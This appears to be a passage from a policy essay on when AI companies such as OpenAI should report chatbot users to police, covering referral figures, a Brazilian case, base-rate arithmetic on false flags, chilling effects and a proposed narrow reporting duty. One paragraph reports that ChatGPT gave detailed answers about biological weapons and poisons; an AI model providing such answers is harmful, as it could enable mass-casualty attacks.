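OpenAI lowered its threshold for contacting the police in steps. In 2025 it said that it might do so when reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as Al-Sibai reported in Futurism. By the time of O'Leary's letter, it no longer expected a user to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the Tumbler Ridge account if it discovered the account today. OpenAI had made at least some of these changes before the families sued in April, so the lawsuits cannot explain all of them, although the prospect of lawsuits may have contributed.

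On 30 October, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, and promised to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests or which countries they concerned. OpenAI pointed to two cases, one of them involving a farmer in Brazil. Police accuse him of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. A court held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says that OpenAI handed over what he typed but left out ChatGPT's replies.

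The case shows that a warning can reach police in another country in time for them to act. The lawyer's complaint also matters for liability, because a company that selects the evidence can leave out whatever reflects badly on its product.

OpenAI does not report everyone it bans for dangerous requests. Since the summer of 2025, users around the world have sent ChatGPT hundreds of questions about biological weapons and poisons, and some of the answers were detailed enough for someone with a high-school education to follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts without telling the authorities, according to *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다* (이, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Many of those users may have been students or merely curious, but OpenAI was no better able than the police to find out which.

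US law mostly permits AI companies to report misuse without requiring them to. The Stored Communications Act lets the online services it covers give messages to the authorities in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, and OpenAI (2026) makes the same exception in its policy on government requests. But Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act covers ChatGPT.

Bills on AI reporting deal mainly with models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would make developers of the most powerful models tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). That list doesn't clearly cover a person who tells a chatbot about shooting people. California, New York and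 Illinois require incident reports about catastrophic risks, so their rules would not cover it either. In Canada, Eby has called for federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police, according to The Logic.

### Flagging a million innocent people

Any such rule has to account for how rare dangerous users are. Suppose a billion people use chatbots, 1,000 of them are planning violence, and a detector catches 99 percent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 990 planners and about a million innocent people, so about one in a thousand flagged people would be planning violence.

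That assumes the detector judges each user once. If it judges each conversation separately, with the same error rate, and each user has 100 conversations a year, it will wrongly flag about 100 million conversations a year.

Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms. At ten minutes each, a million cases would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for about 80 people. A large company can afford that. If the reviewers refer 90 percent of the planners and 1 percent of the innocent people to the police, the police will get 891 reports about planners and 10,000 about innocent people, so about one report in twelve will involve a real plan.

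Real reviewers would probably do worse, because the million people the software flagged by mistake are those who sound most like planners. They include novelists, players of violent games, people with intrusive thoughts and teenagers trying to shock. OpenAI's reviewers may also lack the time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of messages.

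At its present rate, OpenAI refers around 800 users a year to the police. That is far fewer than the 10,000 false reports in the example, so its reviewers must be stricter or have fewer flags to deal with. Stricter review sends the police to fewer innocent people but misses more of the planners. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has struck the right balance, because it doesn't publish how many flags it gets or what happened to the people it reported.

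A jury in the Tumbler Ridge cases would see one account, whose user became a killer. To judge whether the reviewers were careless, it would also need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI closed that year whose users hurt nobody. Reporting all of them would have been a small burden if there were 50. If there were 50,000, a policy that caught this user would also have sent the police to tens of thousands of other people, and a reasonable company might well have decided against it.

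Liability can push companies to report too much. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an appeal to possible clients by the law firm Edelson PC, asks whether OpenAI's policies took account of the risk of not reporting or "only the risk of over-reporting". That may have been a fair criticism of OpenAI's policies before the shooting. But if courts make companies pay for every attack they failed to report and nothing for wrongful reports, companies will over-report, like Takáts's banks. The police would then have to find someone like Van Rootselaar among thousands of people who had written something alarming.

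### People who stop confiding

Wrongful reports do serious damage even when the police clear the person. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the images, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police found no crime, but Google did not restore the account, and he lost years of email and photographs, the New York Times reported in 2022. 정 points out that under Korean law, a company that hands over a conversation may also face a privacy claim, so it faces legal risk whether it reports or not.

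Reporting may also discourage people from asking for help. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it reviewed threatening conversations and might pass them to the police, many users were furious. The company does not automatically send conversations about suicide to the police, to protect users' privacy, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. People frightened by their own thoughts of hurting someone else get no such assurance, though for some of them a conversation that ends in a helpline number might be the first step towards treatment.

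Psychotherapy provides some evidence of how much this matters. After *Tarasoff*, some American states required therapists to warn of dangerous patients and others did not. The economist Griffin Edwards compared them in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that a mandatory duty raised the homicide rate by about 5 percent. He suggested that patients stop telling therapists about violent thoughts, or that therapists avoid the patients who have them. This is only one study, and states that adopted the duty may have differed in other ways. Therapists are also trained to treat the problem, so losing a patient probably does more harm than losing a chatbot user.

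On the other hand, a chatbot user can leave far more easily than a patient can. OpenAI says that after ChatGPT began giving her safer answers, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the updates and would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent, according to the company. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that OpenAI now plans to let ChatGPT end conversations with people who fixate on violence, and may pause their accounts. That denies them ChatGPT's help with an attack, but some will switch to a company that does not monitor conversations, or to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

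A narrow reporting duty would lose fewer of them. It could require a report only when a trained reviewer has concluded that a user poses a credible threat of serious violence, and protect the company from liability if the reviewer was careful but wrong. The law could also require larger providers to run a basic monitoring programme and publish how many people they flag, how many they report and, where the police tell them, how many of the reports were justified.
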